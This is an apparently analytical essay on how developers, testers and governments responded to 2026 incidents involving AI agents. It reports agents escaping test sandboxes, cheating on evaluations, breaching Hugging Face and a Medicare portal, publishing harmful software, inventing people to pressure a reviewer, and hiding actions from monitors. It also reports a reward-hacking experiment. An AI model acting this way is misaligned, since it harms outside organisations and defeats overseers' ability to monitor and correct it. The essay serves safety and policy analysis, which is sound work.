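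A longer takeoff may also begin much sooner. On Davidson's figures, if takeoff lasts two years longer and AGI is equally hard to build, full automation comes three years earlier and AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks comes five years earlier. People would have two more years with systems that resemble the dangerous ones, but five fewer years to prepare before such systems exist. Christiano believes that no current plan for alignment is especially likely to work without a lot of trial and revision, which is a reason to value the two extra years more highly. Developers who deliberately slow down during the takeoff avoid this tradeoff, because they can lengthen the takeoff without making it start earlier.

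## Do visible failures lead to a response?

A visible failure makes later systems safer only if someone notices it, tells the people who can act, and fixes what went wrong. In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into outside computer systems without permission, and the records are good enough to date most of these steps. Developers usually changed their practices within weeks of learning about a failure, but sometimes took months to learn about it. Lawmakers had not settled on binding rules by December. The fixes so far have done more to contain agents than to change how they behave.

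### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using tasks that were supposed to run without internet access. Its agents got online anyway, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the attack. Some agents that found the board refused to take part. One hesitated, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead.

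OpenAI had early warnings. An agent left the first message on 12 May, and in late May an internal team saw the messages and forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service, security staff opened an incident and began repairs. The people leading that response did not know about the message board and unknowingly erased it during the repairs, but by 8 July the agents had built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

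The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, about six weeks after the internal team's observation. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

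OpenAI had a tool that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the tool's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the tool's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

### The Medicare portal

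In June, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, while researching medical spending. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records. The access is usually dated to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to the government to 10 September, 84 days later. According to the documents behind Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the access happened early on 19 June Australian time, which makes the gap 83 days.

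OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had documented it by 12 August. The company therefore took up to 54 days to discover the breach, and at least another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in October that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

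The government then added delays of its own. OpenAI had written to a public inbox for security tips, and staff noticed the message a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, and the public on 24 September. In the meantime, the agency's head of information security said he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent, a sign that victims can also have reasons to delay disclosure.

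### Anthropic's tests and the British ones

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later, on 23 July. It searched 141,006 runs and by the next day had found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

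The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. The oldest recognised that the systems belonged to a real company and kept attacking. The second convinced itself again that it was in a simulation and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, while the newest stopped. Anthropic is cautious about reading this as progress because there were only three incidents, and they happened under different conditions.

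Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two it had reached had not noticed anything. Congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He may be too harsh, but Anthropic kept running these tests for about three months after the first break-in without finding it.

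The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar failure between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of its 122 test runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says general security monitoring raised the alarm and staff had stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

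These tests began four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The disclosure had prompted Anthropic to review its records within two days, but it had not yet changed how AISI ran its tests. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it admits that it did not reconsider this practice quickly enough as models improved. The lesson was less obvious for AISI, though, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment and AISI's was open by design.

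### How long did it take to find out?

The delays in the table run from the first break-in or unauthorised action.

| Incident | First action | Until the developer or tester knew | Until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 9 days | 10 days |
| British test runs | 25 July | 3 days | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | Up to 54 days | 97 days |
| Anthropic's three organisations | April | About 3 months | 3–4 months |

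In the two cases with short delays, a live security alert led staff to the agents. In the other two, developers found the failures by searching old records, which they did only because of the attack on Hugging Face. They have since found many more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents by late October. The company was spending more than $500,000 a day on the review.

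One visible failure can therefore lead to the disclosure of many hidden ones. Several of the failures disclosed after July had happened in the spring, so the number of disclosures is a poor measure of whether failures were becoming more common.

A review finds only the kinds of failure it covers. Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity tests, but in October the company disclosed a failure in a much more ordinary task. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Nobody processed them. The August applications came after Anthropic had started looking for this kind of overreach elsewhere.

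### What the developers changed

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The announcement came 36 days after the attack on Hugging Face, if the attack ended on 13 July, or 37 days after the last Hugging Face event in OpenAI's timeline. OpenAI's use of the past tense suggests that the two weeks were already over, in which case the pause had begun by 4 August, about three weeks after the attack.

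The pause was narrow, and OpenAI stressed that it did not cover all research, training or products. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold through at least 26 August. OpenAI's stated reasons included not only the attack but also rapid progress in its research and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. Without the attack, the company might still have slowed down because of Astra, though perhaps later or for less time.

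The new monitoring may matter more than the pause. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. After the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. If it works as intended, staff would stop a failure like July's after about an hour.

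In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI says it found no easy route to the internet that agents could have used while hiding from its monitors.

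Outsiders cannot fully confirm this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that a review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs. Their earlier study of the Hugging Face attack left out the warnings of May and June because OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

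Anthropic responded to the break-ins by pausing outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly pausing its internal ones, and stopping its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, both kinds of test were running again and most of the training had resumed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes two measures Anthropic took before anyone knew about the break-ins. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and in the spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic admits that this earlier effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where its models then went beyond their permitted limits.

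### Did anyone slow down for longer?

No company committed to slower progress after these pauses. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed a letter calling for more coordination on the pace of AI development. Anthropic says the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate as soon as possible, but it has not offered to wait by itself. Casar had asked whether Anthropic would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had safeguards guaranteeing that the incidents would not happen again, and he reports that its reply did not address the question. The summer's pauses also had little visible effect on Anthropic's pace, which METR found in October had doubled.

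Noahpinion argues that a slowdown would achieve little. If an intelligence explosion is possible, halving the rate of progress would only delay it by a few years, for example from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. The essay accepts that frightened governments could slow progress but not stop it. Yet two to five years is long compared with the weeks developers needed to repair their test environments in 2026. Noahpinion's better argument is that safety researchers could not keep up once an explosion began, so the extra years would help only if researchers solved the important problems before the explosion began.

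### How binding was the response?

Companies can start a voluntary pause much faster than a government can pass a law, but they can end it whenever they choose. The table lists the main responses, starting with the least binding.

| Response | Who can enforce it | Connection to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' letter on pacing | Nobody | Part of a debate that the incidents intensified |
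| US federal practices for handling incidents | Nobody, since they are voluntary | Published in October, days after a new disclosure |
| Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies themselves | Mostly caused by them |
| White House demand for immediate disclosure | The federal government, by means still undecided | Followed Anthropic's October disclosure |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Department, if it becomes law | Introduced before they were public |
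| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, if it becomes law | Sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack |
| Australian AI law planned for 2027 | The Australian government, if it becomes law | Already planned, now possibly stricter |

The two US bills show how hard it is to separate a response from work already under way. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced the reporting bill on 25 June, almost four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure. On 23 July, two days after the disclosure, he and Ted Lieu introduced the shutdown bill described in Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. It would let the government order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing, according to Asianet Newsable's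 *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Few people can draft a bill in two days, so they had probably been working on it already and used the attack to win attention.

The reporting bill would give developers seven days from discovering dangerous activity to tell the Commerce Department, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 19 August, about three weeks before it told Australia. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that. It also might not have covered the warning signs of late May, because the team that saw them did not escalate them. A deadline that starts at discovery gives developers no reason to look harder for dangerous activity and may even discourage them from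 doing so.

Senators have responded in different ways. At a hearing on 30 September, the Republican Josh Hawley proposed making companies liable for attacks by their agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that this put him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Three Democrats introduced a separate bill on managing AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that a bipartisan group of senators was working on another bill in September. People close to the talks said the main reason for that bill was an Anthropic researcher's resignation, so a person's public warning apparently influenced those senators more than the agents' behaviour did.

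In October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put a defence official in charge of designing a way to report them. Three federal agencies published their voluntary practices the next day, so they must have begun writing them earlier.

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, although the question did not separate fear of rogue agents from anger about data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that it was still unclear at the start of December what lawmakers would do with this mandate. Incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

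The Australian government was already preparing AI laws for 2027, and policy experts cited in Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) think the Medicare breach may make the laws tougher. The government set up a task force and is considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), OpenAI has apologised and promised to notify victims immediately in future.

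### Warnings in nuclear power and aviation

In other industries, too, warnings have failed to reach the people who needed them. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at its manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, soon recommended clearer instructions for operators, but the company did not send them to its customers. In March 1979, operators of another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, at Three Mile Island, made the same mistake after the same kind of valve failure, and part of the core melted. By the end of that year, the American nuclear industry had founded an institute to inspect plants and share lessons from mishaps.

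The warning at Davis-Besse came 18 months before the accident, while OpenAI's internal team saw its agents' messages only about six weeks before the attack. In both cases, somebody noticed the problem, but the people running the system never learned what it meant. AI companies have less time to pass on a warning because the next model or test may be only weeks away.

Aviation shows what a regulator can do when it already has the power to act. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, American regulators told pilots how to handle the fault but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the regulators grounded the aircraft three days later. It stayed grounded for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and the regulators had approved new pilot training.

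Regulators therefore took the first crash too lightly, even though it killed 189 people and they had full authority to stop the flights. After the second, they decided when the aircraft was safe enough to return. OpenAI made that decision for its own models, after 11 days. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two crashes killed 346 people and the agents of 2026 are not known to have hurt anyone. But if AI regulators get similar powers only after deaths on that scale, much of a short takeoff could be over by then. For this reason, Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare emergency measures and activate them when evidence of danger appears.

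### Did the changes reach the cause?

All three organisations have acted on the conditions that made the failures easy. OpenAI and Anthropic now isolate their tests better and watch them as they run, and AISI is introducing similar controls. Anthropic asks its partners to check that every task has a solution and to tell a model what it must not do, not just what it cannot do. OpenAI is rewarding models in training for stopping when a task is broken. These changes address real causes, since unsolvable tasks played a part in both the OpenAI and AISI cases.

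They don't fully explain the behaviour. At AISI, some agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. A deeper cause may be training that rewards cheating. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards without doing the work. In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model misbehaved less without this training. Anthropic does not think rewarding cheating is the only cause, but the experiment is good evidence that it can produce behaviour like that seen in the summer.

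Removing such environments is hard. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments for various faults during the April freeze, but its human reviewers still wrongly dismissed some later warnings as false alarms. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that cheating becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

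The two-year response time in the earlier example of usable failures is therefore much too long for repairing a test environment, which took days or weeks, but it may be too short for correcting the tendency to cheat. OpenAI illustrates the problem with a game-playing agent from about ten years ago that learned to circle a boat-racing course collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Researchers understood at the time what had gone wrong, but they still have no reliable way to prevent it.
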